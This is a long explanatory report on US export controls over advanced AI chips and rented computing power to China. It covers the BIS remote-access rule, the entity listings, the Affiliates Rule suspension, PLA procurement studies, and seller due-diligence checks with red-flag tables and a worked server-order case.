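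Most of the evidence favours the companies. BIS told the public twice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and as recently as May 2025 it tied its warning about foreign cloud providers to weapons and military intelligence. It would also have had less need for a new rule if the old ones already covered these deals. The government's position is stronger where a data centre was a front for a Chinese company, because that company was arguably the real recipient.

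In *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Morales (2026) reported that Nvidia had warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations. But in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, had ordered and written its rule on remote access. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, following a presidential order.

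*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Outside drafting does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it. But BIS officials have to answer questions about terms that others drafted, and they will decide the licence applications.

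The government also put the rule into effect before asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. There was a good reason to act quickly, because advance notice would have given companies time to sign contracts and ship chips before the deadline. But notice would also have let cloud companies point out problems, such as pooled machines, before they had to comply.

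BIS announced the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the resignation had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The idea for the rule was older, though the timing made it look like a reaction to the scandal. A US agency had been studying such rentals since at least August, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited".

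### Costs to cloud companies

Some cloud companies had begun to lose Chinese business before the rule appeared. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told data-centre customers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the complaint that the requirement would "definitely hurt business".

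For a large provider, BIS's threshold is much stricter than Nvidia's condition. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while earning 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese companies. If those companies rented 49 percent of the chips, they would have about 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold that triggers section 744.24. A small provider with 700 H100s could rent all of them to Chinese companies without reaching BIS's threshold, but it would not meet Nvidia's condition.

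The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licences, as BIS had little time to decide on applications before the count.

The government considers the security gain worth the lost business. BIS says Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would help protect America's lead in AI. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much rented computing power has gone to military work, so they don't provide enough information to compare the security gain with the lost business.

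### Will customers turn to Chinese chips?

A Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Its orders would help Huawei pay to develop better chips, and the company's engineers would adapt their programs to Huawei's chips. Both effects could outlast the restriction. The cloud companies that lose its business would also buy fewer American chips.

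This argument assumes that Huawei can supply enough chips to replace the rented ones. The Institute for Progress noted in 2025 that Chinese factories could not make Huawei's most advanced dies at scale. The Chinese government was pressing companies to buy domestic chips before November 2026, so a rise in Huawei's sales would not by itself show that the rule caused it.

Chinese companies may instead train models in China and run them abroad, according to SemiAnalysis, whose view AIAIAI.FYI reports. The work done abroad could then stay below the threshold, because training needs thousands of connected chips, while a finished model can answer questions on a few servers. The training could still use American hardware, since BIS has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers in China.

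BIS says it still wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The threshold and the exclusion for recommender systems allow some Chinese customers to keep renting it. How much they can rent will depend largely on the licences BIS grants. Data centres with existing Chinese customers will need their licences by 17 February.

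## Which organisations are barred, and how are they chosen?

The rules on advanced chips and rented computing power apply to Chinese companies in general, whatever work they do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also lists particular organisations, and a supplier may need a licence to sell them goods that others in the same city can buy without one. Suppliers can always apply, but BIS generally starts from the presumption that it will refuse if the organisation is on one of its two strictest lists, the Entity List and the Military End-User List.

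### What each list does

| | Entity List | Military end-user controls | Unverified List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for listing | The organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. | There is an unacceptable risk of military use. | BIS could not complete a check on goods the organisation received, for reasons outside US control. |
| Effect | Suppliers need a licence for the items in the entry, often everything subject to the EAR. | Suppliers need a licence for a set list of items, including many ordinary chips and computers. | Suppliers can't use licence exceptions, and need a signed statement from the buyer for goods that require no licence. |

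A committee of officials decides who goes on the Entity List and the Military End-User List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members come from the Defense, Energy and State Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation to the Entity List, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A single department can therefore block a removal.

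The committee can add an organisation to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a law, so it can act before any goods are diverted. The public usually sees only a brief reason for the decision, not the evidence.

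The Entity List began in 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2008) later opened it to broader national security and foreign policy concerns. An entry can now consist of only an address, in which case it covers every organisation that uses that address. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by private notice, for example for supercomputers.

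A listing applies only to goods subject to the EAR. Kevin Wolf, an export controls lawyer quoted in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, says that even a toothbrush made in or shipped from the United States would need a licence to go to a listed organisation. But a listed university can legally buy some Nvidia products if they are foreign-made, fall below certain technical thresholds and contain few controlled parts. BIS has applied special foreign direct product rules to some listed organisations, which bring more foreign-made goods under the EAR.

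The military controls also cover organisations that BIS hasn't named. A seller who knows that an unlisted customer is a military end user needs a licence for the same items as for a listed one. BIS can add an organisation to the Unverified List without finding that it did anything wrong, and can remove it after confirming that it is genuine.

To get off the Entity List, an organisation writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the committee's answer as final. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, but the outcome depends much more on whether the organisation can remove the concern that led to its listing. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that Arrow Electronics, a distributor of electronic parts, won approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action. A commercial distributor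 can change its customers or procedures, but a defence university such as Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the list since 2001, would have to give up part of its purpose.

### The supercomputing listings

In 2015, BIS listed four organisations over suspected nuclear explosive work: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin that received its machines.

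In 2019 BIS turned to the companies and institutes that develop the technology, adding five to its list, including the server maker Sugon, the processor company Hygon and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. BIS listed the institute for developing supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

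BIS added seven more organisations in April 2021. ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities* names the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip organisations: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. BIS said they were involved in building supercomputers that the Chinese military used, in some cases for weapons of mass destruction.

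The Shanghai centre had designed the processor in the Wuxi centre's Sunway TaihuLight. Listing a computing centre makes it harder for the centre to buy American processors, and listing the designer also makes it harder to develop a Chinese replacement with American design software.

BIS later added large commercial server makers to the list. It listed Inspur in 2023 for supporting China's military modernisation. In 2025 it added Nettrix, which former Sugon executives founded in 2019, for developing supercomputers and providing Sugon with "significant manufacturing capabilities".

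Listed centres still try to buy American hardware. In June 2026 the Jinan centre awarded a contract worth 148,500 yuan ($22,000) for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). Nvidia openly sells the DGX Spark in China, so buying it is a problem only because the centre is listed. Selling the standard RTX 5090 to any Chinese buyer requires a licence, but Nvidia also makes a reduced version for China. The announcement doesn't specify which version the centre ordered, and it gives the quantity only as "one batch".

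### Subsidiaries, new names and new companies

Under BIS's traditional approach, a listing covers a company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. BIS has to find and list each subsidiary separately, and the parent can then set up another. A listed organisation may also order under a different name, as the National University of Defense Technology did when it obtained chip-design software from the American company Cadence.

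The Wire China found signs of links between listed companies and newer firms in Nvidia's partner network. Changkuai, which says it was founded in 2023, has a website registration number that belongs to Hygon. The three inventors named on its ten recent patent applications also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. Another partner, Rithmax, registered with telephone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries use, and at least 22 of its inventors share names with inventors at an Inspur company.

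Shared names alone could be a coincidence or reflect ordinary job changes. Combined with shared telephone numbers and nearly identical advertising, they are a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish who controls the newer firms. None of the companies answered The Wire China's questions.

Many suppliers to the military have even less history to check. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies 374 firms behind military computing purchases. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, found that these included large distributors but also single-employee firms that existed only to bid for contracts from one listed buyer. Some had switched from trading food to distributing GPUs and changed their names on the same day.

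### The 50 per cent rule

In September 2025 BIS extended its listings to affiliates, using a standard the US Treasury had long applied to financial sanctions. Under this Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faced the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and some Treasury sanctions lists, but not the Unverified List.

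In an example from BIS, listed company A owns 35 per cent of company C and listed company B owns 15 per cent. Together they own 50 per cent, so C faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of company D, the rule also covers D, even though A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25 per cent.

Sellers could no longer rely on searching the government's screening list for a name, because the list didn't include these affiliates. They had to investigate ownership, and BIS could penalise them for a mistake even if they didn't know about the listed owner. A seller who knew that a listed organisation held a stake but couldn't establish the stake's size had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS also told sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign.

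The rule would still not cover some of the doubtful cases. According to The Wire China's ownership data, investment funds of the Xiamen local government own all of Rithmax, so sharing telephone numbers with Inspur would not bring it under the rule. The rule would also not cover Aivres, the seller in the Indosat deal, because it is American and Inspur owned too small a share. A company founded by a listed firm's former executives can have no listed owner. BIS can still list such companies by name, as it did with Nettrix, but listing Nettrix took six years.

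For the most advanced chips, the headquarters rule already requires a licence for any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule therefore mattered most for weaker chips, ordinary servers and other goods that unlisted Chinese companies can usually buy without a licence.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set it to return automatically a year later. On 9 November 2026, the last day of the suspension, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed the return until 10 January 2027.

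BIS gave no reason for the delay, but China made a matching announcement the same day. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, to carry out an agreement from the two countries' latest trade talks. The United States appears to be using the rule as leverage in trade negotiations. In 2025 BIS argued that the old standard was insufficient to protect national security, yet exporters are now following it again.

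### What procurement records reveal

Chinese public bodies, including parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests for bids and contract awards, and researchers search these documents for the names of restricted chips. Besides WireScreen, McFaul and Bresnick at CSET have done this for military AI projects, and they reported their results in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). Another CSET study looked at who wins the contracts. Baptista's Reuters investigation, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), and *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, concentrate on universities and research institutes.

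| Study | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 military and government records, 2019–2025 | More than 540 name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years | Hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026 |
| CSET | 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards, 2023–2024 | 1,560 organisations won contracts. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three quarters reported no state ownership. |
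| Baptista | 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 | Universities and institutes, several with close defence links, bought restricted chips or rented access to them. |
| C4ADS | Contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. |

Some of the requests were for plainly military work. In January 2024 a cyber unit sought four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared signals. The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology.

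Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. Its cybersecurity school had also rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months. Another of its institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s, for simulations of structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations for both civilian and military aircraft, so the stated purpose doesn't show which the institute intended.

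The main weakness of these studies is that a request or an award doesn't prove delivery. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points this out about the WireScreen records, although WireScreen itself announced that the military "has been acquiring" the chips. Some of the records also date from before the controls. However, Baptista notes that Chinese agencies must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, so an award is better evidence than a request, which shows only what a unit wanted.

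The public documents also show little about where the chips came from, so an H200 in Xi'an could have been smuggled or licensed for a different buyer. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that researchers can't use these documents to estimate the military's total holdings. Secret purchases don't appear in public records, and a search for American chip names will miss a unit that has switched to Huawei.

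Small orders of chips can be useful to an army, because password cracking, signal modelling and adapting a finished AI model all need far fewer chips than training a leading model from scratch. Nvidia says it is "silly" to suggest that the Chinese military relies on a small number of its chips, because China has more than enough domestic ones. It also points out that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, and the quantities in the records are tiny by that standard.

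Military units also kept asking for Nvidia chips by name, which is hard to explain if domestic ones served equally well. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones. The New York Times reports that the Jiangnan Institute had to reissue some of its requests after the 2022 and 2023 controls because the original purchases fell through. This suggests that the institute wanted the American chips and that the controls made them harder to get.

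The lists are harder to apply when a listed organisation rents computing power, because nobody ships chips to it. For example, the PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing provider in China, a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time.

### Is every large Chinese buyer a possible military supplier?

People who favour broad controls argue that the lists can't keep up with military-civil fusion, which encourages the armed forces to buy from private companies. In CSET's sample, the vast majority of private vendors and research institutions that won military AI contracts were not under US sanctions. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, told The Wire China that the Communist Party's control over universities sets China apart from other countries that use academic research for national security.

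BIS argued in 2023 that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China's military. McFaul and Bresnick have since found PLA requests for systems that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including one to coordinate a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek, which used American chips for training, publishes its models for anyone to download. A PLA unit can therefore use one without DeepSeek's help, and adding the unit to the Entity List would not prevent this.

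Critics reply that this reasoning turns a control on particular users into a ban on a country. The Chinese embassy in Washington accuses the United States of stretching the concept of national security to blacklist companies unfairly. If any large Chinese organisation counts as a possible military supplier, the US government can restrict one without specific facts about it, and the organisation can do nothing to clear itself.

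The critics can also point to many restricted purchases for ordinary research. C4ADS's examples include hardware for a hospital's AI platform and a tender for chips to operate a container terminal by remote control. The two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical were for its management school. A listing covers the whole university because BIS can't see which department uses a chip, but this means the restrictions also affect people with no military role.

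The seven universities with the closest defence ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, are all on the Entity List. In 2019 between 13 and 26 per cent of employed graduates from six of them worked for defence contractors, according to The Wire China. That is a strong link to the arms industry, though most graduates went elsewhere. The University of Illinois withdrew one Beihang University graduate's offer of a federally funded doctoral place because of the Beihang connection. The graduate said military work was a small part of Beihang's activity and compared it with defence research at American universities.

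The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. There is good evidence that the Chinese military draws on civilian companies and their AI models. There is much less evidence that a typical Chinese buyer will hand its chips to the military, and most of the procurement records The Wire China reviewed don't include the buyer's intended use. More investigation and better lists could reduce the risk of buyers passing on chips. But if the main danger is that the army uses openly published models, only a limit on the computing power available to Chinese developers, including civilian ones, would help.

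US policy combines both approaches, since BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to all of China but approves some H200 sales. Those approvals depend on BIS being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. CSET's researchers, who support strong controls, also want the United States to judge Chinese organisations on evidence so that harmless collaboration can continue.

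## How should a seller check who the customer really is?

A seller can check in minutes whether a buyer's name is on a US list. For most other buyers, the seller's duties depend on what it knows about them, and it can't legally stay ignorant on purpose.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a seller knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, a sales manager who reads that servers will "go on to Shenzhen" and deletes the email is disregarding a fact. Telling customers to leave the headquarters box blank is deliberate avoidance, which BIS calls self-blinding and forbids.

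Under BIS's long-standing general "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, a seller who sees no warning signs, or red flags, can usually accept what a customer says. If a red flag appears, the seller has to ask about it and should hold the order until there is a good explanation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since come to expect more of sellers. When it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, sales to many countries could go ahead without a licence, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains. Officials then had fewer licence applications from which to learn who was buying, so sellers had to do more of the checking. On the day it stopped enforcing the rule, BIS also published the *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists red flags and recommended checks for AI chips. In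 November 2026 BIS went further, saying that chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

BIS can also give companies knowledge by publishing a warning. In May 2025 it announced that certain Huawei Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as passing BIS's own knowledge to industry, since a company that has read the warning can't easily say it suspected nothing. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, expected BIS to rely more on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge.

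Under some rules, whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the seller knows. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* notes that BIS wrote the headquarters rule this way in 2023. A seller who properly investigates a buyer's parent company and is deceived may therefore have broken no rule. A shipment to Shanghai, however, needs a licence whatever the seller believed.

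A seller that breaks the rules risks the fines and prison terms that apply to any violation of the EAR. It can also lose its export privileges, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists among the penalties the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened over Huawei's chips. BIS says it may also put foreign companies on the Entity List for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if the companies committed no violation. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Rescind and Replace* (2025), objected that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge.

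### The check, from first inquiry to later orders

The seller starts by writing down every party to the sale and its role, from the purchaser to the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends asking new customers for a business licence. If the customer plans to resell the servers, the seller should get the next customer's name and address.

The seller then searches the US lists for all these names and their addresses. A match on the address alone can matter, because a listed organisation may order through another company at the same address. The James Martin Center's *Red Flags*, an undated checklist for exporters, also suggests checking company websites, LinkedIn, news reports, Japan's list of foreign end users and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities. These can reveal military work by organisations that the United States hasn't listed.

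The seller should next trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent and record where that company has its headquarters. It should also note large minority owners, especially if BIS's suspended 50 per cent rule returns in January 2027.

The stated use has to fit both the customer and the order. A hospital might plausibly order eight GPUs to read scans, but it would need to explain an order for 800. If the customer is a cloud company, the seller also has to ask who its customers are, because they will be using the chips.

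A seller can check the site by comparing its electricity, cooling and floor space with what the servers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells sellers to request a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers and that the end user has permission to operate there. It recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor. It also asks sellers to look more closely at data centres that can supply at least 10 megawatts to these servers, because such sites could train large models for Chinese companies.

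After this, the seller asks the customer to sign an end-user statement. BIS's suggested version includes:

- the customer's line of business, contact details and role in the sale
- the end user's name and address, if it is a different company
- the delivery and installation addresses
- where the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents have their headquarters
- the items and their control codes
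- whether the customer will use the items, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power
- a promise to follow the EAR and pass the same duties on to later buyers.

A customer that is a cloud company also signs a statement that it won't give Chinese companies access to the chips to train AI models. The signature doesn't prove that the customer's statements are true, but it commits the customer to details that the seller can check. BIS gives the example of a telephone number that doesn't match the country where the customer says it is located.

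The seller can then ship, apply for a licence or refuse. It should not ship while a red flag remains unexplained, and the EAR prohibit shipping if the seller knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The seller keeps its records for five years, including its reasons for accepting the customer's explanations. It repeats the relevant checks when the customer changes owners, asks for delivery to a different location or places a much larger order.

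### BIS's red flags

BIS's guidance of May 2025 lists 11 red flags for advanced chips, and most have an innocent explanation:

| Red flag | What it may be evidence of | How an innocent buyer could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022. | Somebody created the customer to replace a buyer that the controls cut off. | It is an AI start-up founded in 2023. |
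| It received some before October 2022 and far more afterwards. | It has begun buying for others. | Its AI business grew. |
| It gives only a home address but orders too many chips for personal use. | It has no place to run them. | The founder hasn't yet signed a lease with a data centre. |
| It has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. | It is a shell company, or it hides part of its business from foreign suppliers. | It finds customers through personal contacts, or its translation is out of date. |
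| The installation address is unknown, or the customer won't or can't identify its headquarters or parent. | The chips are going elsewhere, or the parent is Chinese. | It is still choosing a site, or its investors want privacy. |
| The goods are consigned to a business with no need for them, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder. | The real recipient is staying out of the paperwork. | A bank is financing the servers, or a forwarder is combining several deliveries. |
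| Its address matches or resembles that of a listed party. | The same people are trading under another name. | Both rent offices in a large tower. |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company. | The end user has no real operations. | Its lawyers provide its registered address, and its servers are in a rented hall. |
| The purchaser is in a country for which these chips need a licence. | Somebody is trying to avoid the licence. | It has a licence or expects the seller to apply for one. |
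| The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space. | Some of the servers will never run there. | It is waiting for a grid connection. |
| A cloud company can't confirm that none of its users have headquarters in China. | It is renting chips to Chinese companies. | It sells through resellers and doesn't know all the users. |

The first two red flags apply to nearly every growing AI company, because such a company either bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or has probably bought more since. Sellers can use these flags to decide which customers to question, but they are weak evidence that a customer is lying.

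For example, suppose one buyer in 50 plans to divert the chips, and 25 of the 49 honest buyers are companies founded too recently to have bought chips before the controls. If the dishonest buyer is also a new company, a seller who stops every new company will stop 25 honest buyers for each dishonest one. If the seller instead stops buyers who refuse to name an installation address, and only the dishonest buyer and one honest buyer refuse, the seller will be right half the time.

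Counting red flags can mislead a seller because several may have the same cause. A new company often has no website, no purchase history and an address at its lawyer's office, simply because it is new. A shortage of electricity at the site is stronger evidence of a problem, because being new doesn't explain why a company would order servers it can't run.

### The James Martin Center's red flags

The *Red Flags* checklist covers strategic goods in general, including machine tools and parts for weapons, so it pays more attention to military links and unusual shipping:

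| Red flag | What it may be evidence of | How an innocent buyer could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is less than five years old. | It is a front. | It is a start-up. |
| It has military links, a licence to make arms, bad publicity over weapons proliferation or a place in a strategic industry. | The goods will support a weapons programme. | One division does defence work, and another placed the order. |
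| Its website has a Communist Party page. | It has close ties to the Chinese state. | Many ordinary Chinese companies have party branches. |
| A university laboratory in a strategic field has government funding or links to national laboratories. | Its research serves the military. | Governments fund most basic science. |
| A civilian customer wants a military-grade product when a civilian one would do. | The use is military. | The equipment has to survive heat or vibration. |
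| Delivery dates are vague, or the route or destination is odd. | The goods are going somewhere else. | The building is late, or the usual port is congested. |
| The destination country has no industry that could use the product. | The country is only a stop on the way. | The government is trying to build that industry. |
| The customer pays cash for something that buyers usually finance. | It wants to avoid a lender's questions. | It has just raised money from investors. |
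| It orders an incomplete system or only specific parts. | It is spreading a project among suppliers. | It is repairing a machine it owns legally. |
| It declines routine maintenance. | It doesn't want engineers to see where the machine is. | It employs its own technicians. |

The checklist treats Hong Kong as a warning sign mainly of diversion to China, and former Soviet countries as a warning sign mainly of diversion to Russia. For Russia, it also lists wholesalers, payment in cryptocurrency and websites that offer to help customers avoid trade restrictions. Such websites are hard to explain innocently. For China, it adds links to the Thousand Talents Plan, a state programme for recruiting scientists, though many researchers joined it for ordinary academic jobs.

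A seller should ask why a buyer refuses maintenance, especially for AI servers. These servers are expensive and break down often, so a buyer who gives up free repairs is losing money.

### A worked case: 2,000 servers and three megawatts

In a hypothetical case, a ten-month-old company orders 2,000 servers with eight H100s each for a 3-megawatt data centre. The company and the data centre are in a transit country, which many goods pass through on their way elsewhere. Advanced chips exported to that country don't always need a licence.

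The seller can start by estimating how much electricity the servers need, assuming that each draws 10 kilowatts when busy and that cooling and electrical losses add 30 per cent.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 |
| Power for the servers | 2,000 × 10 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| Power for the whole site | 20 × 1.3 | 26 megawatts |
| Servers the existing site can run | 3,000 ÷ 13 | 230 |

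The order needs nearly nine times the power available, so the company has nowhere to run about 1,770 of the servers. Better cooling wouldn't close the gap, because the H100s alone can draw 11.2 megawatts, at 700 watts each.

That doesn't show that the chips are going to China. A company might order early because chips are scarce and expand the building while it waits. But that expansion would be a large, expensive construction project and would leave plenty of evidence, such as a contract with the grid company, building permits, transformers on order and a lender.

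The price raises a separate question. At an assumed $250,000 a server, the order costs $500 million, and a ten-month-old company must have got the money from somebody. The seller might ask:

| Question | An answer that would help clear the sale | An answer that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the other 1,770 servers run? | The grid company confirms a contract for 30 megawatts, and a visitor sees the new hall under construction. | In a partner's building, which the buyer won't identify |
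| Who owns the company? | A Japanese telecoms group, which confirms this itself | A holding company whose owners the buyer won't name |
| Who is paying? | The parent and a bank that has inspected the project | An unrelated trading company in Hong Kong |
| Who will use the chips? | Named companies in Japan and Europe, which confirm their contracts | "Various clients", with no names |
| Why is the delivery address a freight forwarder? | The forwarder will store the first 230 servers for two weeks while the hall gets its racks. | The forwarder has instructions to send them abroad. |
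| Who will install and repair them? | The manufacturer's engineers, at the site | The buyer wants neither installation nor repairs. |

Even if all the answers are good, the seller has no reason to deliver all 2,000 servers at once. It can send 230 first and release the rest in batches as the new power supply comes online, with a site visit before each batch.

Some truthful answers would mean that the sale needs a licence. If the buyer says its parent is in Shenzhen, the sale needs one, and BIS presumes denial. If the parent is Japanese but most of the chips will serve an AI company in Shanghai, the sale needs a licence under section 744.24, and BIS decides case by case. The full order comes to about 253 million TPP, 21 times that section's threshold, so Chinese customers would exceed the threshold by using 758 of the 16,000 chips. The 230 servers that the site can run now would also exceed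 it if they all served Chinese customers.

The buyer might instead respond to the question about power by cutting its order to 230 servers. The building would have enough power for those, but the seller still wouldn't know where the rest of the original servers were meant to go. If the seller accepted the smaller order without asking, it would be disregarding a known fact.

### Vetting a data centre once, in advance

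A seller can't force a bank to open its records or a foreign government to vouch for a company. In October 2024, BIS tried to shift this checking to officials by extending its validated end-user programme to data centres. The programme already let approved companies in China and India receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The extension covered countries where AI chips needed a licence, except China and the other D:5 countries.

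According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an applicant had to describe its current and potential customers, its dealings with listed organisations and how much computing power each use required. It also had to explain its physical security, cybersecurity, staff access, suppliers and network. Its government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then assessed the application together.

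Officials tailored the conditions of approval to the risk, for example by barring staff of listed organisations or limiting the computing power that companies from countries of concern could use. The data centre had to accept American inspections and report every six months what chips it had, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could move chips between its own approved sites but couldn't pass them to anyone else in the country.

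An honest data centre operator that planned to buy chips over many years could submit one demanding application instead of many smaller ones. Sellers still had to obtain a certification from the operator before the first shipment, but they no longer had to decide for themselves whether to trust it. But a small company might not have the staff to prepare such an application, and no company could qualify if its government refused to help.

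In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, divided the data-centre programme into universal and national versions. The November 2026 rule removed the programme from the regulations, according to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). If that is right, the programme ended just as it would have become more useful, because the same rule extended licensing to five more countries.

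### Where the check fails

The check works best when the seller deals directly with the user. Many chips pass through a server maker, a distributor and a local reseller before they reach a data centre. Each company may question only the next one, so a sale based on a false answer near the end of the chain can look normal to the chip maker. The James Martin Center says checks by cloud companies must be combined with effective checks by hardware producers, but the producer is often the company furthest from the user.

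Ownership searches fail because some countries don't publish the owners of private companies, and others record only the legal shareholder, who may be acting for somebody else. A seller can ask for the company's private ownership records and turn down a buyer who refuses, but it usually can't tell whether the records are complete.

Documents are also weaker evidence than they look. A business licence shows only that someone registered a company, and a signed statement shows only that someone signed it. An auditor's report can be much stronger evidence, but only if the auditor is independent, since an auditor that depends on a data centre for future work has a reason to be lenient. BIS recommends certified third-party auditors for data centres but doesn't specify who should hire them, whereas for H200 exports to China it requires a laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test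 the chips. Even a careful auditor sees the data centre only on the day of the visit.

A seller may not want to know who the customer really is, because each question can lose a sale and the answers may give the seller knowledge it would otherwise have lacked. The EAR therefore treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. But an investigator then has to show that the seller avoided the facts on purpose, which is harder than finding an email that states them.

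A distributor with a profit margin of 10 per cent would earn $50 million from the invented order. The maximum civil fine, at twice the value of the sale, would be $1 billion. If the distributor thinks it has less than a one in 20 chance of paying that fine, the sale looks profitable on average. Prison and the loss of export privileges change the calculation for a company that expects to be in business for decades. They may do less to deter a small foreign reseller, which can close and leave American officials with nobody they can easily punish.

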